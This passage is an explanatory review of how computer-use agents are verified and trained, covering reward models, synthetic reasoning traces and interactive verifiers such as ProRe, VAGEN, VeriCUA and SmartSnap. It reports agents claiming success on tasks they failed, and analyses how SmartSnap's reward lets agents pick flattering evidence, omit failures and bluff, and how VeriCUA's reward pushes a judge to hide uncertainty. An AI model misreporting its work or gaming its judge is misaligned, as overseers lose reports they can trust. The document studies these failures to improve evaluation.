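This avoids the problem of lenient judges, because GPT-5.2 creates the mismatch itself and does not have to detect a failure in a long record. The resulting example can also be hard to judge, since the successful and failed versions show exactly the same screens.

About 23,000 of the dataset's trajectories come from AgentNet, a collection of recordings of people using computers, and 7,000 come from ScaleCUA, which also covers phones. Half of the examples from these two sources count as failures because their instructions were altered. The remaining 23,000 trajectories are attempts by 30 agents at OSWorld tasks. OSWorld's checkers labeled these attempts and passed 32% of them.

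An altered instruction produces an unusual kind of failure, in which a competent user does a slightly different job from the one requested. Agents fail in other ways. They stop early, click the wrong button, repeat themselves or report work they never did. The test results suggest that this difference matters. The table gives accuracy on held-out runs for ExeVRM, the model it started from, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, the most accurate general model in the test:

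| Test runs | Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | ExeVRM-8B | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on Ubuntu | 71.4% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| People on Ubuntu | 69.0% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| Mac and Windows | 66.5% | 89.0% | 81.0% |
| Android | 64.5% | 83.5% | 78.0% |

Training helped least on the agents' runs, the only group with real failures, and the general model still did better there. ExeVRM also accepted only 77.7% of the agents' successes, compared with 84% to 95% in the other groups. Its overall accuracy of 84.7% therefore depends heavily on failures constructed the same way as those in its training data.

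The untrained model already did best on the agents' runs, which left less room for improvement, and those runs cover only ten tasks. Still, ExeVRM may have learned something specific to the artificial failures, such as the way GPT-5.2 words an instruction. Testing it on mismatched instructions written by people would show whether it had.

### Can an AI agent write the judging rules?

Labels are of little use to a prompted judge until someone turns them into rules. Rosset and colleagues had Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, write the Universal Verifier's prompts from scratch, starting with only the verifier's code and a list of design principles.

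After each revision, Claude Code ran the verifier on the 140 trajectories that the researchers' own annotators had labeled. It aimed to raise the verifier's kappa with those labels, and the system undid any change that increased the false-positive rate. A separate agent checked that Claude Code was not copying test cases into the prompts.

Claude Code's kappa leveled off at about 0.55, while the expert who wrote the original prompts had reached about 0.7 after 32 experiments. Claude Code therefore reached about 79% of the expert's kappa, somewhat better than the 70% of expert quality that Rosset and colleagues report. They also say Claude Code needed only 5% of the time, but this compares one calendar day with three weeks, not hours of work.

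When the verifier failed runs over trivial points, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses are free to audit, the expert wrote a general rule that separates minor faults from critical ones. Claude Code more often responded to this kind of error by adjusting a threshold or tightening the wording to fix a single case. Large changes like the expert's produced the biggest gains, and rubric design alone accounted for about half of the total improvement.

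Claude Code did better when it started from the expert's finished prompts, and it eventually passed the expert's best score. Its most effective change was to give the final judge the rubric score and require the judge to name a specific critical problem before failing a run that had earned at least 95% of the points.

Some of this apparent progress may be noise. Claude Code kept four of its ten revisions. It had first undone one of those four because kappa fell, then restored it after rerunning the verifier with unchanged prompts and finding that the score it was trying to beat had been high by chance. The expert and Claude Code also tuned their prompts on the same 140 trajectories used to score them, so both versions may do worse on new runs.

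Claude Code took over much of the rule-writing, but it relied on human labels to decide which revisions to keep. That makes errors in the labels hard to remove. If annotators have missed a failure, as the Browserbase annotators apparently did at first, a revised rule that catches it is scored as wrongly rejecting a success. This lowers kappa, so Claude Code may undo the improvement.

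## Why is it hard to record the reasoning behind an agent's actions?

An annotator can judge a trajectory long after the run, because most of the evidence is in the screenshots. The reasoning behind each action is harder to recover, because a recording of someone at a computer shows what they clicked and typed but not why.

Agents need examples of the reasoning behind actions because they write out a thought before each action. Developers can ask people to explain their actions as they work, which is slow, or have a language model write reasons for actions that people have already recorded. The model can produce any number of explanations, but some may be false even if they fit the actions perfectly.

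### What a log of clicks leaves out

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs in the background on an annotator's computer. It records the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the operating system's description of the windows and buttons. One task can produce thousands of mouse movements and key presses, which software merges into a short list of clicks, drags and typed text. The software then pairs each action with an image of the screen just before it. For a click, it uses an image from before the mouse began to move, because a cursor already on the button would reveal where to click.

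Even after this processing, the data doesn't include the reasons for the actions. A model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 27,000 trajectories of this data completed only 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks. Their full recipe, which adds written reasoning, reached 18.5% with about the same number of trajectories, though it also changed other things, such as the mix of general training data.

According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, models that learn only from actions tend to copy the visible steps of a procedure without learning the logic behind them. In the speaker-notes task, a recording shows someone clicking below a slide, typing, and moving to the next slide. A model can learn that sequence without learning that the text has to come from notes.docx. It would then type something under every slide, as the agent in the failed run did.

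Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, trained a 3B model with and without written reasoning. They measured how often it chose the same action as the person in recorded web tasks, and how many tasks it completed on AndroidWorld, a live phone benchmark:

| Training | Reasoning | Recorded web actions matched | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 32.0% | 13.0% |
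| Fine-tuning | No | 35.2% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | 42.7% | 25.2% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No | 43.4% | 12.2% |

Without reasoning, the model matched recorded web actions slightly more often but completed fewer than half as many live tasks. Each step of a recorded task starts from a screen that a person reached, so following a familiar pattern is often enough, whereas in a live run the model has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The contrast is less consistent than the table suggests, because reasoning did help the model match recorded actions on phones. AndroidWorld also has only about 116 tasks, so the 13-point gap after reinforcement learning is about 15 tasks.

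Public datasets contain little reasoning. Yang and colleagues counted the tokens of reasoning per step in web and phone datasets and found none in four of them, 11 in AndroidControl, and 85 in the most detailed version of the AGUVIS collection. Their own dataset averages 210 tokens per step, all written by a model.

### Asking afterwards, and asking aloud

ByteDance first tried to add reasoning to actions it had already recorded. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* calls this pilot ineffective because the annotator's thinking was nearly impossible to reconstruct. The report gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible.

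Suppose an annotator doing the speaker-notes task pastes the remarks for slide 8, notices that they mention a chart that isn't on the slide, and switches back to notes.docx to check whether they came from the wrong paragraph. The remarks are correct, so the annotator copies the ones for slide 9. The recording shows someone going back and forth between a document and a presentation. If asked about this switch a day later, the annotator would probably say it was to fetch the next remarks, because that was the reason for all the others.

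ByteDance replaced the pilot with a think-aloud protocol, in which annotators say what they are thinking while they work. Psychologists have long used this method to study reasoning. It fell out of favor largely because transcribing and annotating the recordings took too much labor for large samples, according to *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers automated both tasks and recorded 640 people reasoning aloud as they played the Game of 24, a mathematical puzzle.

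ByteDance uses a similar method, with a recording tool that runs on annotators' own computers alongside their normal work. Speech recognition transcribes what they say, a language model rewrites the transcript as coherent reasoning, and software lines up each thought with the action on screen. The pipeline also checks that the actions can be executed and removes duplicates, and two annotators review the data.

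The annotators include experts, who demonstrate complex tasks, and novices, who work out unfamiliar ones by exploring, making mistakes and searching the web. The novices supply exploratory reasoning that experts can't, and an agent needs this reasoning in software it has never used. For example, an expert opens the notes pane without comment, while a novice might say that the pane isn't in the Insert menu and then try View.

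Speech would probably have preserved the doubt about slide 8. But people rarely explain habitual actions, and what they say is often fragmentary. If the annotator mutters "wait, is that the right one?", the rewriting model has to infer what "one" refers to. ByteDance also uses software to vary the wording and "enrich" the reasoning, so the finished text may include reasons the annotator never said. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* has no experiment that isolates the effect of the spoken data, so the data's value to the agent is unknown.

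### Correcting the model while it works

Even well-recorded demonstrations leave out most of the screens an agent reaches through its own mistakes. ByteDance used to have annotators correct trajectories after the model had finished, but this revealed the model's weaknesses only after a task had failed.

For UI-TARS-2's fine-tuning data, annotators instead work with the model in a live virtual machine. At each step, the latest version of the model proposes actions along with its reasoning. The annotator accepts one or provides a better thought and action. The machine carries out the chosen action, and the model makes its next proposals from the new screen.

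In the speaker-notes task, the model might propose typing a summary of slide 8 into the notes field. The annotator would reject this, write that the user's remarks are in notes.docx, and open the document. The training data then includes a correction for the step where the current model would have gone wrong. ByteDance regularly updates the model and the tasks so annotators keep addressing the agent's current weaknesses.

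The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* slightly overstates the case when it describes this data as strictly "on-policy", meaning that it reflects the states the current model visits. After a correction, the next screen results from the annotator's action, so the run stays closer to a competent path than if the model had acted alone. If annotators stop every mistake before it happens, the data will also contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

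Accepting a proposed thought is also weaker evidence than writing one. The annotator may agree with the action and barely read the reasoning, or may defer to a plausible explanation. Some of the Browserbase annotators may have deferred in this way when they read the Universal Verifier's verdicts.

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), by the SeerRay Team, describes a phone agent whose training data deliberately includes mistakes. Annotators replay a failed run and find the first key error, because most later errors follow from it. They supply the correct action and a short reason. In a separate set of examples, the wrong action stays in the history, and a stronger model takes over from the failing agent to show how to recover.

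These reasons are easier to write afterwards than the ones ByteDance's pilot tried to recover, because the annotator doesn't have to remember what they were thinking. They only have to explain why an action was wrong, which is usually visible in the recording.

### Reasons written to fit the action

A language model can add reasoning to recordings far more cheaply than people can, but it usually has the recorded action before it writes the reasoning. This can lead to post-hoc rationalization, which the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* defines as reasoning that justifies a known action instead of deriving it from the current state and the task.

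A model might explain the switch back to notes.docx by writing, "Slide 8 is finished, so I'll get the remarks for slide 9." This fits the action and everything before it, but it isn't why the annotator switched. An agent trained on this explanation learns to fetch the next paragraph but doesn't learn the more useful habit of checking text that looks out of place.

An explanation that differs from the annotator's real reasons can be just as useful for training if it is true and leads to the right action using only what was known at the time. Rationalization does more harm when the model misdescribes the screen or uses hindsight, for example by having the agent expect a file-format dialog that has not yet appeared.

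OpenCUA's pipeline uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three roles. A reflector compares the screens before and after each action and labels the step correct, wrong or redundant. A generator then writes the reasoning from the task, the history, earlier reflections and the recorded action. For mouse actions, it also receives a red marker at the click position and an enlarged image of the surrounding area. A summarizer rewrites vague instructions and rates the whole trajectory.

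Wang and colleagues use demonstrations even when they contain mistakes. The agent isn't trained to imitate steps that the reflector marks as wrong, but those steps stay in the history, so the reasoning at the next step can identify the mistake and correct it. In a test with about 17,000 trajectories, replacing an earlier method's shorter reasoning with these reflective traces raised success on OSWorld from 11.5% to 15.3%, or about 14 more tasks out of 369. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent became better at correcting itself, but the test doesn't measure this directly.

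In *Mobile-Agent-v3*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid rationalization by hiding the recorded action from the model that writes the reasoning. The model sees only the history, and they keep its reasoning only if that reasoning, used by itself, leads to the recorded action. On some steps the model never arrives at that action. If a person confirms that the action was reasonable, the researchers show it to the model and ask for reasoning that supports it. The hardest steps, where an agent most needs good reasoning, are therefore the most likely to end up with a rationalization.

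In GUI-Libra, the model that writes the reasoning sees the recorded action but may choose a different one for a good reason. Yang and colleagues then apply two filters. In the first, Qwen3-VL-8B predicts the action ten times from the same input, and they discard the step if fewer than three predictions match the recorded action. In the second, a larger model draws a box around the button or field mentioned in the reasoning, and the recorded click has to fall inside it.

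The filters cut 170,000 steps to 81,000. In tests with a 3B model, fine-tuning on the smaller set matched recorded phone actions 4.5 points more often than fine-tuning on all the data. But the first filter tests whether an action is predictable, so it also removes correct actions that an 8B model wouldn't predict. The second removes steps where the thought describes one button and the action clicks another. Neither would remove the false explanation about slide 9, because it names the right document and predicts the right click.

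Xiaomi-GUI-0's training data divides the reasoning into five fixed fields. The table shows how they could record the real reason for checking slide 8:

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What is on the screen, with no reference to the next action | Slide 8 has no chart, but its notes describe one |
| Reflection | Any conflict with the previous plan; otherwise omitted | These may be the wrong remarks |
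| Plan | The next few steps, updated or replaced as needed | Check the document, then continue to slide 9 |
| Decision | The action and its justification | Switch to notes.docx to compare the text |
| Memory | Completed work, useful values and failed approaches | Slides 1 to 7 are finished |

A strong vision-language model, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, fills in the fields under two rules. The decision must follow from the observation and the plan, and it must match the recorded action exactly. If it doesn't match, the model rewrites the reasoning. Separating the observation from the decision makes it harder for the model to include the action in its description of the screen. But the model is given the action from the start and can still mention only what supports it. For example, the observation "Slide 8 has notes, slide 9 does not" is true but leads to the wrong explanation.

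### Learning to work backward from an action

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoT-Factory*, train a model specifically to supply missing reasoning. Their main experiments use recordings of agents working in a computer terminal, where both the commands and the results are text. The method works as follows:

1. At 70,724 points in 1,341 recorded runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads the history, writes its reasoning and proposes an action. The action doesn't have to match the recorded one.
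2. Zhu and colleagues reverse these examples. They train a 4B model to write DeepSeek's reasoning when it receives the history and DeepSeek's action.
3. The 4B model then writes reasoning for the recorded actions in other runs. It can't see what happened after each action.
4. A checking model decides whether the reasoning could plausibly lead to the action. It also splits the reasoning into separate problems and plans, and checks each one against the history.
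5. The 4B model gets up to eight attempts per step. If none passes, the step stays in the data, but the agent doesn't learn from its reasoning.

DeepSeek wrote its reasoning before it chose an action, so the 4B model learns from reasoning that was not written to fit a known answer. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked a model to keep trying until it reproduced the recorded action, 26% of steps remained unsolved after eight attempts. Letting DeepSeek choose its own action left fewer than 1% unsolved and used half the compute.

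In a long history, a short action can have too little influence on the reasoning. The 4B model therefore scores each possible next token twice, once with the action (ℓ_c) and once without it (ℓ_u), and combines the scores:

ℓ = ℓ_u + w(ℓ_c − ℓ_u)

With w = 2, the setting they used, a token that scores 1.0 without the action and 1.5 with it gets a final score of 2.0. Doubling the action's effect in this way raised the share of first attempts that passed the checks from about 70% to 89%.

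Zhu and colleagues then trained another copy of the 4B model, Qwen3.5-4B, as an agent. The table gives its average success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, after training on different versions of the data:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 18.35% |
| Actions only | 3.33% |
| Actions, with the original reasoning as context only | 19.48% |
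| Actions and synthetic reasoning | 26.96% |
| Actions and original reasoning | 28.46% |

Synthetic reasoning did almost as well as the original on one benchmark. That benchmark appears to have 89 tasks, so the gap is little more than one task. Across eight measures on six benchmarks, synthetic reasoning recovered an average of 68% of the gain from the original reasoning. It lowered the score on GAIA, a test of general assistants, because the trained agent sometimes failed to submit a final answer.

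Training on actions alone cut the agent's score to 3.33%, far below its score with no training. Part of this drop may come from teaching a model that already reasons to stop reasoning. GUI-Libra's 3B model started out much weaker, at 3.5% on AndroidWorld, and fine-tuning without reasoning raised it slightly, to 5.2%. The drop is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a computer-use agent, although reasoning helped in both settings.

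The checking step may also be harder to apply to computer-use agents. A terminal history is text, so a model can look up whether a file exists or an error occurred. For a computer-use agent, the model would have to find the same facts in screenshots, which general models often misread when they judge trajectories.

### Why a good prediction can rest on a false reason

One way to score a piece of reasoning is to measure how predictable it makes the recorded action. For history h, reasoning r and an action made up of tokens a₁ to a_m, the score is

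ℓ(a | h, r) = −Σ log p(a_j | h, r, a₁, …, a_{j−1}), summed over j from 1 to m

A lower score means that the model assigns the action a higher probability after reading the reasoning. The formula doesn't test whether the reasoning is true. For example, suppose an agent has filled in the last slide with the wrong text and is about to click "Save". The thought "all the planned remarks are in place, so I should save the file" makes that click very likely, even though the planned remarks are not in place. The true thought that the notes don't match the document would make the click less likely and get a worse score.

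Zhu and colleagues show real cases in which reasoning with an arithmetic mistake or a wrong account of the current state scored better than the original. They also tested two methods that use this kind of score, one to choose among candidates and the other to reward the model that writes the reasoning. Agents trained on the methods' output reached 13.10% and 10.48% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, both below the untrained model. The methods differed in other ways too, so the score may not account for the whole drop.

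A more direct comparison used 50 of the tasks and changed only the check. The agent succeeded 31.3% of the time with no check on the content of its reasoning. When a model gave an overall judgment of each piece of reasoning, the success rate was 30.6%, and the judgments often changed when the model was asked again. Splitting the reasoning into separate claims and checking each one raised the rate to 37.3%. The gain amounts to only three tasks, but it supports checking reasoning for truth as well as for fit.

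### Does reinforcement learning make the traces unnecessary?

Agents that can learn from the results of their own attempts might not need examples of reasoning for long. During UI-TARS-2's reinforcement learning on GUI tasks, the average length of its thoughts fell steadily while its rewards rose. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* suggests that once the model can predict the correct action, it earns the reward without thinking further, and that agents make progress on these tasks mostly by interacting with the screen.

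Shorter thoughts may be just as important, however. UI-TARS-2 had already learned from human and synthetic reasoning before this stage, and a brief thought may be enough to choose the right action. The falling length of its thoughts shows only that the trained model needs fewer words on the tasks it is practicing.

GUI-Libra's results are stronger evidence that reasoning still matters. Reinforcement learning improved the model that had never learned to reason, but it scored only 12.2% on AndroidWorld, compared with 25.2% for the model that had learned to. When Yang and colleagues prompted the better model to act without reasoning, its score fell to 18.3%. Their reinforcement learning rewarded models for matching recorded actions, not for succeeding in live attempts, so an agent that learned from live attempts might close more of the gap.

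After fine-tuning, GUI-Libra's 3B model located the right place to click 76.2% of the time when it reasoned first and 81.0% when it didn't. Reinforcement learning closed this gap, raising accuracy to 83.4% with reasoning and 83.2% without.

Rewarding the outcome does little to make the reasoning true, because a successful attempt reinforces any false thoughts about the screen along with the correct clicks.

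In games, UI-TARS-2's thoughts grew longer each time it reached a harder level, then shortened as it mastered that level, which suggests that longer reasoning is still useful when a task is new and harder. The decline in thought length on GUI tasks may also reflect familiarity, in which case an agent would need to reason at length again in an unfamiliar application.

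## Can a verifier learn more by operating the computer after the agent has stopped?

A reward model that reads only the record of an attempt is limited to what the agent saw. But the computer is usually still running when the agent stops, so a second agent can open the saved file, look up the setting or scroll to a slide that never appeared on screen. Verifiers that do this have beaten record-only judges in several tests. They also take longer, and their clicks can change the result they are checking.

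### What a perfect reader would still miss

One OSWorld task asks the agent to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt in which the agent opened the notification panel and tried to click the switch, but the panel closed. The next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success, although the mode was still off.

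The position of that switch is hidden state, a fact about the computer that the record doesn't show. Suppose two attempts leave identical records, but the switch is on after one and off after the other. A reward model that reads only the record gets the same input both times, so it can only guess. If 80% of attempts with that record succeeded, even the best such model would judge only 80% of them correctly.

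*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 321 desktop runs built around this problem. A judge can usually assess 40 of the tasks from the screen. Another 192 depend on the contents of a file, and 89 depend on settings or other hidden values. The benchmark deliberately emphasizes tasks that depend on files or hidden values, so these proportions are a poor guide to ordinary computer use.

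The best record-only judge was still right on 78.8% of the runs. When the final screen looks plausible, the file is often correct too, so a judge can guess correctly without proof. This may be why the Youtu-Agent Team attributed very few of the errors it examined in CUARewardBench to missing evidence.

Shi and colleagues' own verifier lists the conditions for success and checks each one with shell commands, file readers or clicks. It reached 86.9%. In one run, the agent had changed a spreadsheet from the command line, but the open window still showed the old values. A judge given only the screen marked the run as a failure, while the verifier read the file and accepted it. Wei and colleagues' inspection programs also read state that isn't visible on the screen, but each program covers only one application.

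### A planner and an explorer

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking between two models. A general model, the reasoner, works out what should be true if the agent succeeded and writes a short checking task. If the original task was to take two photos, the checking task is to find the newly taken photos in the gallery. A second model, trained to operate phones, carries out this check. It then summarizes the original run and its own findings as two sets of claims, and the reasoner decides whether the two sets confirm or contradict each other.

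Checking a task is easier than doing it, because the verifier only has to reach the right page. On AndroidWorld, the phone agent V-Droid completed 53.6% of the original tasks and 66.7% of the checking tasks, which took fewer than half as many steps.

On AndroidWorld runs by three agents, ProRe's accuracy averaged 93.7%, compared with 88.4% for the best record-only judge. Average F1 rose more, from 63.6 to 83.0, but most of that gain came from one weak agent that completed only 7.9% of its tasks, or about nine. On runs by V-Droid, another of the three agents, F1 rose only from 91.0 to 93.4. Accuracy rose less on two other phone benchmarks, by 1.5 and 3.0 points.

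Access to the phone alone raised accuracy only slightly, from 88.8% to 89.5%, with checking tasks written from a simple template. Accuracy reached 91.4% when the reasoner planned the checks and 93.1% when the system also organized the findings into claims.

### Reading the record before exploring

ProRe explores even when the record already settles the outcome. VAGEN, the verifier that Cui and colleagues developed, works from cheap evidence to expensive evidence:

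1. It reads the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes.
2. If it can't decide, it requests earlier screenshots.
3. If it still can't decide, it runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the interface itself.

In the Do Not Disturb run, the earlier screenshots showed the switch off and then an empty desktop. VAGEN took a new screenshot, which showed a notification that the mode should have blocked. It then opened the panel, found the switch still off, and confirmed this from the command line.

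Cui and colleagues compared the verifiers on OSWorld-Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all of them and human labels as the standard:

| Verifier | Accuracy on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accuracy on runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best record-only judge | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% |

VAGEN also needed fewer steps than ProRe, averaging 17.4 against 25.2. Removing its ability to operate the interface lowered its accuracy, measured against the benchmark's checkers, by 3.7 points, while removing shell and Python access lowered it by 1.1. When Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on 6,000 generated tasks, using VAGEN's verdicts raised the model's success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, while using ProRe's raised it to 30.5%.

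These results depend on a capable model. In a later test by Wang and colleagues, VAGEN's procedure averaged only 64% agreement with checkers when it used Qwen3-VL-4B. Shi and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B access to the interface but no list of conditions. It rejected many more successful runs than it had from screenshots alone, probably because it treated its own failure to find evidence as a sign that the agent had failed.

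### Making the agent prove its own success

In *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the agent that did the task also collects the evidence. When it finishes, it submits a few step numbers, and software retrieves the action at each of those steps with a text description of the screen that followed. The judge receives only the task, the agent's final message and this evidence.

The agent can also take extra actions to produce better evidence. After it clicks "Add extension" in a browser, for example, it can look for the new icon in the toolbar, because a closed dialog doesn't prove that the extension loaded.

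On AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks, this training raised an 8B model's success rate from 10.1% to 36.2% and a 32B model's from 18.1% to 34.8%. Fine-tuning on examples had brought them to 26.8% and 29.0% before reinforcement learning began. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained by the same reinforcement learning with an ordinary judge, so it is unclear how much the self-collected evidence contributed.

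An agent that selects its own evidence has a reason to omit its failures, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Taking the evidence from the real history prevents the agent from inventing a screen, but the agent can still choose screens that make it look successful. In the speaker-notes task, an agent that filled in slide 8 and skipped slide 9 could submit only slide 8. It would also have no reason to show the judge a slide it had deleted by accident.

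The judge must not assume anything the evidence doesn't show, so a careful judge should reject slide 8 as insufficient. But the reward penalizes long submissions, to keep agents from overwhelming the judge, and the agents ended up submitting about 1.5 pieces of evidence per task, which is rarely enough to cover twelve slides. The reward also encourages bluffing, because an agent that has failed gains nothing by admitting it. Relevant evidence earns 0.2 even if it proves failure, and an accepted claim of success earns another 0.8.

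### VeriCUA: learning what to check and when to stop

ProRe and VAGEN leave the choice of checks to prompted models. For VeriCUA, Wang and colleagues train a model to make that choice. The trained model, called the Judge, never touches the computer. A second model, the Probe, is an existing GUI agent that carries out the checks and whose weights stay fixed. They work in a loop:

1. The Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved.
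2. It gives one of three verdicts: success if every check is satisfied, failure if any check is violated, and uncertain otherwise.
3. A verdict of success or failure ends the process. If the verdict is uncertain, the Probe receives the unresolved checks and has up to 15 steps to find evidence.
4. The Probe returns updated marks and selected screenshots, and the Judge gives a new verdict. The Judge can call the Probe at most twice.

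On the speaker-notes task, a prompted GPT-5.4 directed the Probe to compare the slides one by one, and the Probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained Judge directed it to look for a slide with no notes. The Probe found one, which was enough to prove failure. This shortcut wouldn't catch an agent that typed the wrong text under every slide, because every slide would have notes.

A check can also include where to look. One task required the Presenter Console, a feature of the presentation program, to be off. The Probe found the setting in two steps when the check included its location, the Options window in the Tools menu. Given only the condition, the Probe searched for nine steps and never found the setting.

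The Judge learns from a reward that depends on whether its final verdict matches the checker and whether it used the Probe:

| Final verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Uncertain or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A needless probe costs the Judge 0.3, and a wrong verdict costs it more if it never checked. Let *p* be the chance that an immediate verdict is correct, and *q* the chance that a verdict after probing is correct. If the Judge always reaches a verdict, the expected rewards are

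immediate verdict: 1.0p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

verdict after probing: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

Probing therefore increases the expected reward when q > 1.7p − 0.4. If the Probe could always settle the matter (q = 1), this would hold only while *p* was below about 82%. A Judge that is 85% sure gets a higher expected reward by answering at once, even with a perfect check available. The schedule saves a great deal of probing, but it also gives the Judge a reason to accept some errors that probing could prevent.

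The Judge receives −1.0 for a final answer of "uncertain", even an honest one, which is the lowest reward for any final result. Guessing at random after probing yields 0.2 on average. This pushes the Judge to reach a verdict, but its verdicts then conceal some of its uncertainty.

### One attempt per final state

GRPO works for agents because developers can restore a task's starting state for every attempt in a group. A verifier starts where the agent stopped, and Wang and colleagues argue that they can't reproduce that state reliably during training. Replaying the agent's actions may lead to a different state, states with identical screenshots may have different unsaved edits or open dialogs, and the first probe may change what a second one would find. Each final state therefore allows only one verification attempt.

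With a group of one, the reward equals the group's mean, so the GRPO advantage is zero and the Judge learns nothing. Grouping different final states as if they were attempts at the same problem would break the comparison that GRPO relies on. Wang and colleagues instead use REINFORCE++, which compares each reward with the whole training batch:

A_i = (r_i − μ_B) / √(σ_B² + ε)

Here μ_B and σ_B² are the mean and variance of the rewards in the batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if a batch has eight final states, the Judge might give three correct verdicts without probing, two correct verdicts after probing, one wrong verdict without probing, one wrong verdict after probing, and one uncertain verdict. The mean reward is then 0.30 and the standard deviation about 0.78. The advantage is +0.90 for a correct verdict without probing, +0.51 for a correct verdict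 after probing, −1.29 for a wrong verdict without probing, −0.77 for a wrong verdict after probing, and −1.67 for an uncertain verdict.

This signal is noisier than GRPO's. All attempts in a GRPO group are at the same problem, so its difficulty cancels out. In a mixed batch, a correct verdict on an obvious failure gets the same reward as one on a difficult case, so the Judge has to learn from many batches which of its behaviors led to higher reward.

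The limit of one attempt is partly due to time and storage. A different verifier with the same name, presented in *VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration for Computer-Using Agents* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), saves a snapshot of an emulated phone after the agent stops, so every verification pass can start from an identical state. Cui and colleagues warn that restoring snapshots of virtual machines is slow and takes a lot of storage. With enough time and storage, a developer could try GRPO for the verifier on local tasks, but a snapshot wouldn't restore data on a remote server.

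### What training added

Wang and colleagues trained the Judge only on OSWorld, then measured its agreement with checkers on desktop, phone and web runs. The prompted models in the table used the same loop and the same Probes:

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
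| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| VeriCUA-4B | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| VeriCUA-1B | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the verification strategy matters more than the size of the model. The averages support this, but the results vary greatly by platform. On desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 scored eight points higher than the prompted 4B model and practically tied with the trained one. It lost its lead on phone and web tasks. Training improved the 4B Judge by 8.3 points on OSWorld, 4.0 on MobileWorld and only 1.3 on WebArena-Verified, so much of what it learned seems specific to the desktop.

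The trained Judge used 48% to 60% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with two examples in its prompt. Without any probing, the Judge's agreement with the checker's labels on OSWorld fell from 82.0% to 74.1%. Some of this drop may come from forcing the Judge to stop at "uncertain", which never matches a checker's label.

Wang and colleagues then used the verdicts to train a 4B agent with GRPO on 206 single-application tasks. They tested it on those tasks and on 74 others that involve several applications, counting a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. With the trained Judge as the reward, the share solved rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, or nine more tasks out of 280. With the prompted version of VeriCUA, it rose to 45.7%. On the 74 multi-application tasks, the number solved rose from 13 to 17 with the trained Judge and to 15 with the prompted version. The trained Judge did better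 on both measures, but by only a few tasks.

During this training, the Judge tried to use the Probe on 4.3% of attempts. It decided nearly all the others from the record, so the result is weak evidence that operating the computer helps. Most of the trained Judge's advantage over the prompted Judge may come from reading the record better.

### What 74% leaves unsolved

An average agreement of 74.1% means about one verdict in four differs from the checker's, and on the web more than one in three does. Some of these differences are the checkers' mistakes. Cui and colleagues had two people review the Claude runs that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had rejected, and both judged 34 of them successful, about 9% of all the runs. VAGEN's accuracy was 83.1% against the scripts and 92.9% against the human labels. VeriCUA might also score higher against human labels, but it learned from the checkers' labels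 and may have learned some of their mistakes.

Label errors can't easily explain all of the gap, and the remaining errors are mostly harmful ones, in which the Judge rewards a failure. While scoring the 4B agent, the trained Judge agreed with the checkers on 81.4% of attempts, had a false-negative rate of 4.6%, and left 0.4% unresolved. So in at least 13% of all attempts, the Judge rewarded as a success what the checkers marked as a failure.

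Verification may be easier in this test than in training, because Wang and colleagues kept only trajectories that gave the same outcome in six replays. This excludes the unstable final states that are hardest to verify.

Sun, Yu and colleagues are more cautious and let their verifier abstain. It reached a verdict on 78% of OSWorld runs, and 88.7% of those verdicts were correct. If abstentions count as rejections, it accepted 13.9% of failed runs and 71.3% of successful ones, compared with 27.9% and 75.0% for a judge that read only the record. But the verifier had generous access. On AndroidWorld, for example, it could read every data store that the benchmark's own checker could.

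### When checking changes the result

Verification adds time because the machine has to stay available after the agent stops. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 28.5 steps to attempt a task, and VAGEN took 17.4 steps to check it. Dai and colleagues estimate that ProRe costs 6.3 cents per task, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 cents for judges that only read the record. That is still small compared with the roughly 92 cents they estimate for each attempt.

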